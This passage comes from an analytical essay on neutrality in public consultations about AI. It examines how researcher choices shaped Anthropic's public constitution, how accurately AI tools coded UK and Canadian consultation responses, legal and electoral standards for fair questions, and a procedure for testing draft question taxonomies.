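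This was sensible for an experiment, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold was the "true" one. But the number of ideas in a document written by Anthropic's staff determined how many of the public's ideas were included. If that document had contained 60 ideas, the public's list would have lost its last 35.

Three researchers also merged statements that were nearly the same, such as one about "thoughtful and truthful answers" and one about providing information "in an honest manner". They didn't want an idea to gain weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. But repetition can be a sign that people care about an idea. Some repetition remained after the merging, since at least seven of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* are about honesty, truth or facts.

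Finally, the researchers reworded the statements as instructions for choosing between responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This can weaken a rule. People who agreed that the AI should not say racist things supported a ban, but the reworded instruction only favours whichever response is least racist.

Huang and colleagues call such choices "researcher degrees of freedom" and recommend testing how much these choices matter. The model they trained on the public constitution did about as well on language and maths tests as the one they trained on Anthropic's constitution, and had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions they measured. They didn't train a model on a differently selected public list, so the effect of the selection on the model is unknown.

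### Why the number of groups matters

If 85% of people in each of two groups support a statement, it scores 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which is right at the threshold. With three such groups, it scores about 0.61 and falls below the threshold.

| Number of groups | Score with 85% agreement in each | Agreement needed in each to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 72.3% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 85.0% |
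| 3 | 0.61 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 92.2% |

K-means produces whatever number of groups the analyst, or a rule in the software, sets. With the same votes, that number can determine whether a statement enters the constitution.

The table assumes a fixed threshold, but Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements up to a set number of ideas, so a third group that lowered every score would also have lowered the threshold. However, a third group can also change the ranking. Suppose 86% of both groups support a rule on privacy, while 96% of group A and 76% of group B support a rule on free speech. With two groups, privacy scores 0.74 and free speech 0.73. If the software splits group A into two halves with identical opinions, free speech scores 0.70 and privacy 0.64, because group A's views now count twice. If the list had room for only one of the two rules, the split would change which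 one got in, even though nobody had changed their vote. Splitting an issue into several categories can similarly raise its share of a budget.

### Which statements score well

The score counts only agreement, so passing on a statement lowers it as much as disagreeing does. If 84% of each group agree with a technical rule and the other 16% pass, the rule scores 0.71 and just misses the threshold. A rule that 86% of each group support and 14% oppose scores 0.74 and is selected. The score therefore favours statements that people understand immediately.

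The selection method also favours statements that are hard to object to. The public constitution tells the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities", the "most worthwhile" one and the "most acceptable" one. Anthropic's own constitution has separate principles on medical, legal and financial advice, which the public one lacks. Participants may not have proposed good enough principles on these topics, but a specific rule also gives more people a reason to disagree.

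Some of the selected principles also conflict. Under one, the model should choose the response most likely to go along with the user's questions "without filter", and under another, the least harmful response. The researchers left such trade-offs to the model. They gave no extra weight to the principles people cared about most, so a principle that everybody mildly likes can be selected over one that 80% of people consider essential.

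Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as a sign of common ground on how chatbots should behave. That may be true, but vague statements and agreement bias would also produce it.

### How people and language models code written answers

Sorting written answers into themes is called coding. Analysts usually read a sample, agree on a list of themes, and then mark which themes every answer mentions. Official guidance at the UK Department for Transport recommends a sample of 100 to 200 responses, according to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). A concern that comes up in one answer in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100.

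A language model can read every answer before proposing themes. In the department's tool, a model reads the responses several times, in a different random order each time, and a further step merges the themes it proposes. Officials then read a sample of responses and can add, remove, reword, merge or split themes. After that, several models vote on which themes each response mentions. The tool keeps a separate list of rare themes that might matter for policy.

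To check the coding, analysts compare two coders' work on the same answers. The simplest measure is the percentage of decisions on which they agree, but this can be misleading when few answers mention a theme. Suppose two people read 100 answers and each finds privacy in ten, but only five of those are the same. They agree on those five and on the 85 in which neither found it, so their agreement is 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

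kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both had marked ten answers at random, they would have agreed on about 82% of the answers (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is "moderate" by one common rule of thumb.

Another measure, F1, treats one coder's work as correct and scores the other against it. Precision is the share of the themes a tool marked that were right, and recall is the share of the right themes that it found:

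F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an answer mentions both cost and safety but the tool marks only cost, the tool's precision for that answer is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. British evaluations calculate F1 for each answer and then average the scores.

### Tests of the British tools

The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to code the responses. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested it on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a larger test on a consultation about reforming disability benefits, in which 125 people checked 87,738 responses. The table compares the results with those of the transport tool.

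| Test | Reviewers saw the tool's coding first | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| Transport tool, 11 test questions | No | 0.75 |
| Transport tool, seven live questions | Yes | 0.93 |

Reviewers who see boxes already ticked may accept a doubtful one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. This probably explains some of the gap between the last two rows, but it may not explain all of it, because the two tests used different questions.

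In the benefits test, the F1 between Consult and a reviewer (0.82) was higher than the F1 between two reviewers (0.71). The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult is at least as good as a human process, but the comparison is unfair because the reviewers were all correcting Consult's coding. If two people correct the same draft and each changes a different fifth of the answers, each matches the draft on 80% of answers, but they match each other on only 60%. The draft would have the higher agreement even if every correction was justified and 40% of its coding was therefore wrong.

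The Department for Transport has better evidence. For a sample of its test questions, people coded the answers without seeing the tool's work, and the tool's codes generally matched theirs at least as closely as theirs matched each other. These tools used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but using a better model won't settle which of two careful people is right when they disagree about what an answer means.

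Scores can also change a lot between rounds of testing. The Incubator for AI separately tested Consult on answers that people had sent through a campaign website. Its F1 was 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against another in the first round, then about 0.86 against a single reviewer in the next. A jump that large suggests the score depends heavily on how reviewers do the task or which themes they work with.

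Averages can hide errors that matter to a reader. On one question in the Scottish consultation, Consult found the most common theme in 318 responses and the second most common in 277. After the reviewers' corrections, the first theme had 250 responses and the second had 329. Makinson and colleagues say that corrections had a negligible effect on the rankings, and no theme on that question moved by more than one place, but Consult's original counts put the wrong theme first.

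Consult was also poor at detecting themes missing from its list. Reviewers marked 793 responses as containing a theme that wasn't on the list, while Consult marked 47. Some of the 793 were reviewers' mistakes or negative comments that they didn't know where to put. In the benefits test, reviewers chose "none of the above" for only 4.5% of responses, which the Incubator for AI takes as a sign that the list was complete enough. But a list of very broad themes would also get a low figure. For example, the response from the autistic man's parent would fit under "concerns about safety", but the totals wouldn't show what the concern was.

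### Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a government department, asked the public 26 questions about a new national AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports about 64,600 responses from more than 11,300 participants, an average of fewer than six each. Four language models sorted the responses into themes and subthemes, and staff reviewed the results at several stages. ISED reports "at least a 90% success rate" in categorising responses, but doesn't define success or give a figure for each theme. It also took parts of the published summary directly from the models' output.

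ISED chose eight topics in advance, including commercialisation, infrastructure and "scaling Canadian champions", and organised both the questions and the summary around them. None of the 26 questions mentioned the environment, but people raised concerns about it that appear in the summaries of seven of the eight topics. The environment has no section of its own and isn't among the five key themes in the introduction, though it appears in a later list of overall concerns. Spreading a concern over many headings in this way can make it look minor under each one.

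The summary also gives no numbers for its themes, so a reader can't tell whether "many" respondents means a tenth of them or most of them. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords in the submissions to find out how common each topic was. When BetaKit asked the minister's office how the automated classification had weighted the answers, a spokesperson referred it to the summary and the data file. Keyword counts can miss concerns, since somebody can worry about electricity bills without using any word on the list.

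BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that the government's conclusions echo much of what the prime minister and the AI minister had already advocated, and says it is unclear how the government reached them. The public may have agreed with the ministers, but a question such as "How does Canada get to more and stronger AI industrial champions?" invites ideas for reaching the government's goal, and people who reject that goal have to dispute the question's premise. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* reports that some critics of the process organised a rival "People's Consultation on AI".

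Critics disagreed about how open the government had been. Geist (2026) complained that it had posted the experts' reports but not the public's answers. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, praised it for publishing the data immediately, and ISED's summary directs readers to a dataset of the public's input. Outsiders who have the answers can recode them using a different list of categories, which is a much stronger check than an accuracy figure.

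### Who should set the themes

Most of these accuracy figures measure how well a tool applies a list of themes, but the list itself may matter more. When the transport tool generated its own themes, it found about 75% of the themes people had found in the same answers, and half of its themes matched none of theirs. The Department for Transport also cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which a model both wrote the themes and applied them. Its best F1 score was only 0.45 when measured against the work of people who had done both.

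People might differ almost as much from each other. The department found no study in its review where separate teams drew up lists of themes from the same answers and compared them. It suggests that researchers usually need to agree on one list to code consistently. As a result, there is little evidence of how much the findings of an ordinary consultation depend on who wrote its themes.

Fixing the themes in advance, as Canada did with its eight topics, makes it easy to compare answers between groups or from one year to the next. It also means the organisers commit to a list before they know which one would suit them. But unexpected concerns end up scattered across the themes or in "other".

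Deriving themes from the answers avoids this, and the Scottish officials felt that it reduced their bias. But someone still has to decide how broad the themes should be. The officials split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into one for each characteristic because they needed that detail for their decisions. However, splitting a theme makes each new one look less common than the original. The officials later concluded that they should have changed the tool's list less, since many responses they had marked "other" fitted themes on its original long list.

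In the benefits consultation, the policy team responsible for the reform signed off the themes. The team knows the subject but has an interest in how the opposition looks, and some answers could be labelled either "fear of losing income" or "misunderstanding of the new rules". A group that opposes the reform could help approve the list of themes, as the opponent of animal experiments in Schuman's example helped to write the questions. Losing an objection during coding may also be a legal problem, because British public bodies must conscientiously take the results of a consultation into account, as the Consultation Institute explains.

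Participants can also correct the themes that the AI identifies. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool that records small-group discussions on participants' phones and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room, so people can challenge its interpretation of what they said. This should catch misreadings that an outside reviewer would miss, such as a sarcastic remark that the software took literally. But participants can correct only the account of their own discussion, and they may not be typical of everyone the decision affects.

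The organizers of a large written consultation could similarly send participants the themes assigned to their answers and ask what is missing. The parent of the autistic man could then object to "concerns about safety". But if few people objected, that would be weak evidence that the coding was right, because people tend to accept a chatbot's classification of their answers, and many would never open the message.

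## Which neutrality standards a designer can meet

Organisers make choices at every stage of a consultation, from the first list of issues to the last theme in the report, and many of these choices can change the result. It is tempting to conclude that no consultation can be neutral. The argument for this has three premises:

- Every consultation needs some list of issues.
- People's answers depend on the list.
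- No list is privileged, meaning that none is the correct one from which the others depart.

On this argument, no result is neutral if all three are true. Critics can use this argument to dismiss a consultation's findings, but a sponsor can use it too. A company that faces complaints about its list could reply that any other list would have been just as biased.

### Whether every list is as good as any other

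Designers will find it hard to avoid using a list of categories. An open question doesn't offer respondents a list of answers, but somebody still has to sort their responses into themes. Results can also depend on which open question is asked. The four that Yeager and colleagues compared produced very different priorities.

The list affects answers more on some issues and in some formats than in others. Changing the income brackets shifted the share of a financial aid budget given to poorer families by 45 percentage points, while Höhne and Goerres found no sign that question order affected answers about political solidarity. If Zaller and Feldman are right, people whose considerations all favor the same answer will give that answer whichever ones come to mind. Conclusions are also often more stable than percentages, as in the five American surveys that Roser compared.

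The claim that no list is privileged is plausible if it means only that no single list is the best. Two careful designers could divide up the risks of AI differently and both have good reasons. But some lists are better than others. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014) describes a list that was plainly worse than an available alternative.

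In 2012, Haringey, a London borough, had to replace a benefit that helped poorer residents pay council tax, a local tax on homes. The government had cut the funding, and the borough expected to be up to £5.7 million short. The council sent a questionnaire to the 36,000 households that received the benefit. It first asked how far they agreed that the council should apply the cut equally to all recipients of working age. It also asked whether some groups should keep their full support if others then got less. Both questions presupposed that recipients would bear the cut. The council could instead have raised council tax, spent less on services or used its reserves of £76.8 million, but the consultation document mentioned none of these options. They were realistic, since about a quarter of English councils covered the whole shortfall without reducing this support.

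The court ruled the consultation unlawful but thought it would be disproportionate to order the council to repeat it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Haringey Council Tax Benefit consultation unlawful, Supreme Court rules*. Adding the three missing options would have improved the questionnaire, even if nobody can say what the best questionnaire would have been.

The purpose of a consultation can also make one question better than another. Schuman writes that if he wanted to predict how New Yorkers would vote in a referendum on bike lanes, he would try to match the referendum's wording. Likewise, a company about to adopt a rule has good reason to ask about it in the words it plans to use.

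The argument that neutrality is impossible is therefore weaker than it looks. Having no privileged list matters mainly when reasonable lists lead to different conclusions, because the result then depends on which list the designer chose. This will be true of some results and not others, so someone has to check.

What they should check depends on what "neutral" means. People use the word for at least six standards.

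| Standard | What the designer must do | What would show that the designer had done it |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | Obtain the answers people would give if the consultation had no effect on them | Nothing, because nobody can observe the answer to a question that nobody has asked |
| Neutral intent | Avoid trying to favour any answer | Reasons for each choice, written down at the time |
| Balance | Treat competing positions equally | People on each side accept the wording |
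| Decision invariance | Reach a conclusion that holds in all reasonable versions | Results from several versions |
| Openness to revision | Let participants change the list | A record of what participants changed |
| Full disclosure | Publish whatever could have affected the answers | An outsider could repeat the consultation |

### Preferences that form when somebody asks

The "no influence" standard assumes that people already have a preference, which a consultation either records or distorts. Political theory often makes the same assumption. Most people believe that representatives should respond to what their constituents want, which the political theorist Lisa Disch calls the "bedrock norm". Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022) explains her argument that this norm assumes citizens "form and fix their preferences" before they engage with political institutions.

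Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, writes that researchers expect a democracy to respond to people's preferences but also find that those preferences depend on context, which makes citizens look incompetent. Disch thinks the expectation is mistaken. In her account, representation helps to create political preferences, as when a campaign persuades people that they share an interest.

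On this view, someone who has never thought about whether a chatbot should alert the emergency services has no earlier opinion for a consultation question to distort. If one wording produces 40% support and another 60%, neither figure is wrong, because there was no true figure before anyone asked.

This probably goes too far for most issues. If preferences came entirely from whoever tried to shape them, it would be hard to explain why so many campaigns fail. Zaller and Feldman's theory also offers a middle position, in which a woman can have reasons for and against emergency alerts without having a settled opinion on them. If 80% of her reasons favour the alerts, a consultation that mostly brings the other 20% to mind will misrepresent her.

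Organisers can shape people's preferences unfairly even when those people have no existing view. Suppose two people have never thought about emergency alerts. The organisers tell one that an alert could save a life and that a false alarm could bring the police to the door. They tell the other an invented story about a teenager whom an alert saved. Neither person had a view to distort, but the organisers deceived the second. It would also be unfair to hide an option that the company could choose, or to count people who don't care as opponents.

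The philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed a more general test in 2020. Huang and colleagues summarise his argument that people who want to align AI with human values should look for principles "widely held to be fair" rather than the true moral theory. A fair process for choosing these principles wouldn't give any party an arbitrary advantage, and people who disagree about the principles might still accept its result. By this test, organisers may influence answers as long as the influence doesn't give anyone an arbitrary advantage.

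Huang and colleagues present Collective Constitutional AI as a possible step towards such a process, because all participants had an equal ability to express views and vote. But they did not have the same influence as the researchers, who wrote the seed statements, or the moderators, who decided which contributions other people could vote on. If this gave the company's ideas a better chance than the public's, the process could be unfair in Gabriel's sense even though every participant had the same vote.

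Disch's measure of legitimacy is "reflexivity", roughly how far people can examine and challenge the ways in which others represent them. She applies it to a whole political system, so a single consultation wouldn't have to provide all of it. Newspapers, rival polls, protests and events like the "People's Consultation on AI" that critics organised in Canada can help. However, she is writing about democratic government, where voters can remove the people in charge. Users can't vote out an AI company's managers, so the company's consultation should probably give people more opportunity to object than a government's would need to.

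### Good intentions

Neutral intent is a much easier standard for a designer to meet. Members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research promise in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) not to "knowingly select" methods that yield misleading conclusions. Similarly, Huang and colleagues say they tried not to bias the public's constitution and edited the principles as little as they could.

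Designers can mislead people without knowing it, though. Haringey's cabinet member for finance called the benefit cut "one of the most appalling policies of the government", but the council still asked the people affected a misleading question. Lord Wilson, who wrote the UK Supreme Court judgment quoted here, saw nothing wrong with the councillor's indignation but thought it revealed an assumption that recipients would have to bear the cut.

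Designers are also unlikely to notice assumptions that everyone on their team shares. Tahaei and colleagues concluded that public surveys on AI are vulnerable to Western values and assumptions, including in how they present ethical concepts. Of the 44 papers they reviewed, 11 had no author from the countries where the research took place, and only six had an author from the Global South.

Intent still matters, because it distinguishes a mistake from manipulation. A designer who wants a particular answer can often get it while following every formal rule, for example by privately testing ten balanced-looking questionnaires and using the most favourable one. But outsiders can rarely tell what a designer intended. Reasons the designer recorded when making each decision are some evidence of intent, particularly if they explain why an issue was left out, but a dishonest designer can record false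 reasons.

### Who counts as a side

Balance is easier to check, and the UK's Electoral Commission checks it for referendums. The *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires the Commission to consider whether voters will understand a proposed question and to publish its views. Under the Commission's guidelines, a neutral question doesn't mislead voters or encourage them to consider one answer more favourably than another.

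In 2015, the UK government proposed to ask voters "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "Yes" and "No". The Electoral Commission (2015) tested this wording in five focus groups and 89 interviews, and consulted campaigners, academics and plain-language experts. People understood the question, but some thought it was biased because it mentioned only remaining and made "Yes" the answer for keeping things as they were. The Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question and replacing "Yes" and "No" with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". The government accepted the change, and voters saw the new question in 2016.

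The Commission did not think the first question was "significantly leading". It was more worried that Leave supporters would reject a Remain result as illegitimate. Its interviews were a good way to find out whether people saw the question as biased, but measuring how many would vote differently would have required a split-ballot experiment with thousands of people.

In *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions*, Renwick and Hazell agreed that the government should follow the Commission's advice but doubted that the new question was balanced. They argued that "Leave" works well in a campaign slogan. Two groups had already put it in their names, while their opponents had settled on "Britain Stronger in Europe". A question that treats both sides equally on the ballot paper can therefore still help one of them during the campaign.

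They also worried about who had influenced the decision, because the Commission had heard far more from one side than from the other. Many members of the public wrote to object to the yes-or-no format. The Commission believed that many of the submissions it received were prompted by one from UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the EU, since they used similar text or arrived within a day or two of it. Labour made no official submission. The Commission said it had taken all the submissions into account, but cautioned that they did not necessarily represent the views of the public as a whole.

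Experts also disagree about which format is neutral. Renwick and Hazell report that all but six of the 264 referendums held in independent democracies since 1990 used a yes-or-no question. The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* requires an unbiased question that voters can answer with yes, no or a blank vote. The UK's question doesn't fit that rule, although the Commission chose it to avoid bias.

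A referendum has two obvious sides because the ballot offers two options. The sides in a consultation on AI are much less clear, and dividing opinion into sides raises the same problem as dividing issues into categories. Suppose a briefing gives one page each to a ban on companion chatbots, a licensing system, an age limit, compulsory warnings and no new rules. Every position gets equal space, but four of the five pages argue for some kind of regulation. If the designer merged those four into one position, regulation would get half of the space instead of 80%.

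This objection shows that equal space isn't enough, but a designer can still make sensible choices about whom to include. The options open to the organisation are a good starting point, and Haringey's questionnaire didn't cover even those. The Commission's concern about legitimacy suggests also asking the people most likely to lose whether they would accept a result based on the proposed wording. Some will refuse whatever the designer writes, but if they can point to a missing option or a loaded word, the designer should usually fix it. A briefing can balance positions without treating false claims the same as true ones.

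### Who decides which versions are reasonable

Decision invariance requires the conclusion to stay the same across all reasonable versions of the taxonomy, even if no single version is perfectly balanced. Whether it does depends partly on how the organisation will use the answers. Suppose a company tests three wordings of an item on emergency alerts and gets 58%, 66% and 71% support, with enough participants that chance is only a minor concern. If the company has promised to introduce alerts when a majority supports them, all three wordings lead to the same decision. If it requires two-thirds support, only the third wording leads to alerts. The company therefore has to state its rule before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose a threshold that makes the decision look stable.

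The standard also depends on which versions count as reasonable. A sponsor could choose three that barely differ, so the conclusion is almost certain to hold. An opponent could propose a version so slanted that no conclusion would hold. If a panel of experts chose the versions, the dispute would shift to who should be on the panel.

A partial solution is to let people on different sides propose versions, as Schuman did when the medical society and its opponent couldn't agree on two wordings. He insisted on involving an opponent because people would treat the results almost like a referendum and use them to influence legislation, which is also true of many AI consultations. The organisers could reject a version only for reasons published in advance, such as containing a false statement, omitting an option the organisation could choose, or asking about a different decision. People would still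 disagree about borderline cases, but readers could see whether the conclusion depends on those cases.

The list should also include the organisers' own alternatives, since it would be hard to argue that versions they considered themselves were unreasonable. Huang and colleagues name several other ways they could have built the public constitution. For example, they could have matched the number of principles in Anthropic's constitution instead of the number of ideas, or kept every statement and given more weight in training to those with broad support. They have published their code and the participants' votes, so others could build some of these alternatives.

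A conclusion can stay the same across different versions of the questions and still be a poor guide. If no version mentions children, for example, the results may match only because of that omission. Vague conclusions, such as that AI needs careful management, also pass this invariance test easily. The test is therefore most useful for a specific decision, and only after people outside the organising team have had a chance to say what is missing.

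An organisation still learns something when a conclusion fails the test. The company in the example could say that a majority supports emergency alerts under every wording, but that support reaches two-thirds only under some wordings. It would then have to defend its decision with its own reasons, since it couldn't claim that the public had settled the matter.

### When participants can change the list

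Openness to revision could fill some of the gaps that invariance leaves. Almost every consultation is minimally open because it has a box for comments, as Haringey's questionnaire did. The council received 1,251 questionnaires and 36 letters and emails. The UK Supreme Court judgment mentions at least ten responses that suggested cutting services and at least 11 that suggested raising council tax. If those counts are nearly complete, fewer than 2% of responses mentioned either of these missing options. This fits Schuman and Scott's finding that people seldom give answers outside a list, even when they are allowed to.

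The council also had difficulty understanding people who objected to the cut itself. Paul Nicolson, an anti-poverty campaigner, wrote that the 25,560 households that currently paid no council tax would be unable to pay 20% of it. The council replied that his email was "unclear as to which group you are suggesting we protect". It could record a preference for protecting one group of recipients at the expense of the others, but it seemed to have no category for an objection like his.

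A consultation is open to revision only if participants can get an item added, reworded or removed. The best evidence of this is a published record of the changes they requested, with the organisers' reasons for any refusals. Tahaei and colleagues found that participants in AI surveys seldom give feedback on the design, so few of these surveys could produce such a record. They also cite Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, which puts attitude surveys on the fourth of eight rungs. Arnstein favoured partnerships and other arrangements that involve people more directly in planning.

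Letting people revise the list also has drawbacks. Those who bother to do so may be unusual, as were the UKIP supporters who wrote to the Electoral Commission. They have also usually seen the organisers' draft, which may limit what they think to add. And if the list keeps changing, people who answer in the first week respond to a different list from those who answer in the last.

A designer can reduce all three problems by recruiting a separate random sample to work on the list before the main consultation. They could write down their own issues before seeing the draft. The designer would then finalize the list, so that everyone in the main consultation gets the same items or a randomly assigned version of them. Participants in the main consultation could no longer change the list, but people like them would already have helped shape it.

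### What disclosure can and can't do

Full disclosure is the easiest of the six standards to verify. AAPOR requires researchers to publish the exact wording and presentation of the questions whose results they report, along with any earlier material that could reasonably have influenced the answers. They must also publish their instructions to interviewers and chatbots. For content analyses, they must publish their coding scheme and say whether people or AI did the coding. If they used AI, they must explain what it did and how its output was checked. A slide presentation of Polis results that leaves out the seed statements wouldn't meet these requirements on its own.

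AAPOR's code excludes advice on research design and doesn't require researchers to list the issues they considered but left out. A company could therefore leave privacy out of its questionnaire and still comply fully, as long as it printed all the questions. Readers would have to notice the omission themselves. A designer can go further by publishing early drafts and a list of rejected issues, with the reason for rejecting each.

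Disclosure doesn't remove bias from a question. Most people will see only the headline percentage, and a sponsor may use a long appendix to make a weak result look rigorous. But the other standards depend on disclosure, because people need to see the questions to judge their balance and the votes to rebuild a list. Disclosure also takes little extra work, since the organisers already have the material.

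Designers sometimes shouldn't tell participants everything before they answer. AAPOR members may not mislead participants about a study's sponsor or purpose, but they may say that they can't reveal some information if it could bias the responses. For example, a designer testing two wordings shouldn't tell participants which words differ until they have answered.

### What existing codes enforce

The Electoral Commission and AAPOR deal with different parts of the problem, and public bodies in the UK have a third set of rules to follow when they consult people. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* lists four requirements of a fair consultation, which lawyers know as the Gunning principles:

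- The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
- It must allow enough time for this.
- It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

In the Haringey case, the court said that the council should have briefly described the alternatives and explained why it had rejected them. Purchase notes in an overview of the case that public bodies can still usually consult on a preferred option, but will often have to say much more about the options they rejected than people had previously thought.

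| Rules | Who follows them | Standards they mainly enforce | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAPOR code | Members of the association | Disclosure and neutral intent | The choice of issues |
| Electoral Commission question testing | The Commission, which advises ministers and Parliament | Balance | The substance of the question |
| Gunning principles | UK public bodies that consult on a proposal | Openness to revision and some disclosure | Surveys without a specific proposal |

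*Referendum on law-making powers of the National Assembly for Wales* (2010) shows the limits of the Electoral Commission's role. Some people who tested the proposed question thought "Do you agree" meant "Do you agree with me?", so the Commission suggested "Do you want" instead. It could recommend changes to the question's language, structure and framing, but it had no power to change the substance or introduce new factors that might alter the debate. An equivalent body for AI consultations could correct a loaded statement about emergency alerts, but it couldn't add an item on children.

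The same report shows that a neutral-looking rule can be arbitrary. The Commission listed six examples of the Assembly's responsibilities in alphabetical order "for neutrality". The Welsh version kept the same order, so agriculture (*amaethyddiaeth*) came before education (*addysg*), although alphabetical order in Welsh would reverse them. Alphabetical order prevents a designer from choosing the order to suit a purpose, but it still puts some item first, and which one depends on the language and the designer's name for each item.

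The Gunning principles go further than the other rules in requiring a body to keep an open mind, but they apply more to its decision than to the questions it asks. They also don't cover every request for the public's views. The UK government ran a Disability Survey before it published its National Disability Strategy in 2021. A judge ruled that the survey was legally a consultation and that the government had breached its duties, but the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023). Lewis (2023), in *Specific proposals impacting rights needed to trigger consultation obligations*, explains that the government hadn't asked for views on a specific proposal likely to affect people directly.

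A UK government survey on which AI risks matter most would probably fall outside the principles for the same reason. Legal protection is therefore weakest at the early stage, when the choice of issues most influences what comes later. A government could still follow the principles voluntarily, as could a company, although the principles don't bind companies at all.

None of these rules requires decision invariance, so a designer who wants to meet that standard has to adopt it voluntarily. The Electoral Commission compares alternative wordings, but mainly to find out whether people understand them and consider them fair. AAPOR members can report a result that would disappear under another reasonable wording, as long as they publish the wording they used and don't know that it misleads people.

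### Which standards work together

No designer can show that a consultation had no influence, but the other five standards are compatible if the designer applies them at different stages. The designer first writes down the decision, the available options and the reasons for including or excluding each issue. People with opposing views and a separate sample of participants then revise the draft. Next, the designer finalises a small set of versions, including some that critics proposed, and randomly assigns them to new participants. The final report includes every version, the results for each, and the changes the organisers refused to make.

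This sequence doesn't resolve every conflict. A consultation with several versions needs more participants, so an organisation with a small budget may have to choose between testing the wording and testing the categories. Disclosure can also conflict with privacy, because free-text answers may identify the people who wrote them. AAPOR expects researchers to share their data on request but to remove details that could identify a respondent. Removing those details can remove the context that an outsider needs to recode an answer. The comment about an autistic son, for example, would be much harder to classify without the words "autistic" and "son".

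Balance and invariance can seem to conflict because a critic's preferred wording may favour the critic's side. The designer can accept that wording if the other side also gets a version and the report gives both results, since the set is then balanced even though each version may lean one way. This works poorly when only one side has the time or money to take part, so organisers may need to pay people from less organised groups to help with drafting.

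The conflict between balance and openness is harder to avoid. Suppose a company starts with ten statements in favour of stricter rules for chatbots and ten against, and participants then add 60 in favour and 15 against. Removing 45 of the new statements in favour would restore the balance but discard what people wrote. If the company kept them all, 70 of the 95 statements would support stricter rules, perhaps because one campaign group had encouraged its members to contribute. The company could keep every distinct statement but show participants equal numbers from each side, and have a random sample of people vote. It would then have to decide which side each statement is on, and some will fit neither.

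## Testing a draft taxonomy

A designer can test a draft before anyone bases a decision on it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the decision that the consultation will inform.
2. Ask people with opposing views to draft rival taxonomies.
3. Interview a few people about how they understand the items.
4. Randomly assign the versions to a larger sample.
5. Apply the decision rule to every version.
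6. Publish all the versions and their results.

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its chatbot should refuse risky requests. It asks the public about six of them: how to combine recreational drugs, fast for two weeks, pick a lock, get past a Wi-Fi password, disable a car alarm, and find a stranger's home address. This example and its results are invented.

### Writing down the decision

The company can make the chatbot refuse these requests or answer them with a safety warning. It commits to refusal if a majority prefers that in every version, with each result above 50% by more than its margin of error. In a second question, respondents choose which of the six requests the chatbot should be strictest about. The company will write its first detailed rule for the most common choice.

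It also records five percentage points as the smallest difference between versions that would matter. In *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) advise basing this number on what would change practice rather than on what a study can detect.

Rules that look clear in advance can have gaps. Ding and Feldman registered a rule that their replication would count as successful if at least three of its four studies worked. After collecting the data, they realised they hadn't said how to count a study with three separate questions, so they had to extend the rule. A company can find such gaps early by filling in the results table with made-up numbers and asking two colleagues separately what the company should do based on it.

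### Getting rival drafts

The company asks a child-safety charity and a civil-liberties group to each draft the consultation. Both drafts cover the same six requests and end with the same question: "Should the chatbot refuse, or answer with a warning?"

| Feature | Charity's draft | Civil-liberties group's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | The user; other people | Health; crime; privacy |
| Sentence before the question | "Requests like these can lead to harm." | "Most people who make requests like these mean no harm." |
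| Order | Dangers to other people first | Dangers to the user first |

Each introductory sentence favours its author's side, but both are true, so the company has no good reason to reject either. The first draft puts the request for a stranger's address under the same heading as three other requests, while the second gives it its own heading, a difference that may matter even though the categories look harmless.

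### Interviewing a few people

In a cognitive interview, a person answers a draft question and then explains how they reached their answer. *Statistical Policy Directive No. 2 Addendum*, which contains the US government's standards for these interviews, gives "What were you thinking when you answered the question?" as a typical follow-up. Researchers often interview 5 to 15 people per round. The standards call for people whose experience bears on the subject, not a random sample, so the company might interview a parent, a locksmith and someone who has been stalked.

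Suppose two people think "answer with a warning" means that the chatbot will warn the police. The company changes the phrase to "answer and add safety advice" in every version and starts another round of interviews. It stops when it learns little new from them. The standards also recommend testing a question in the setting where people will see it.

Interviews often lead to many changes. *Applying cognitive interviewing process to refine an instrument for measuring deprescribing experience* describes the testing of a questionnaire for older American veterans about cutting back their medicines. The researchers revised 34 of 58 items. After the first round of interviews, they reworded 31 items, changed the answer scales of 9 and moved 5. In the second round, they dropped one version of some questions after only two interviews because it was so confusing.

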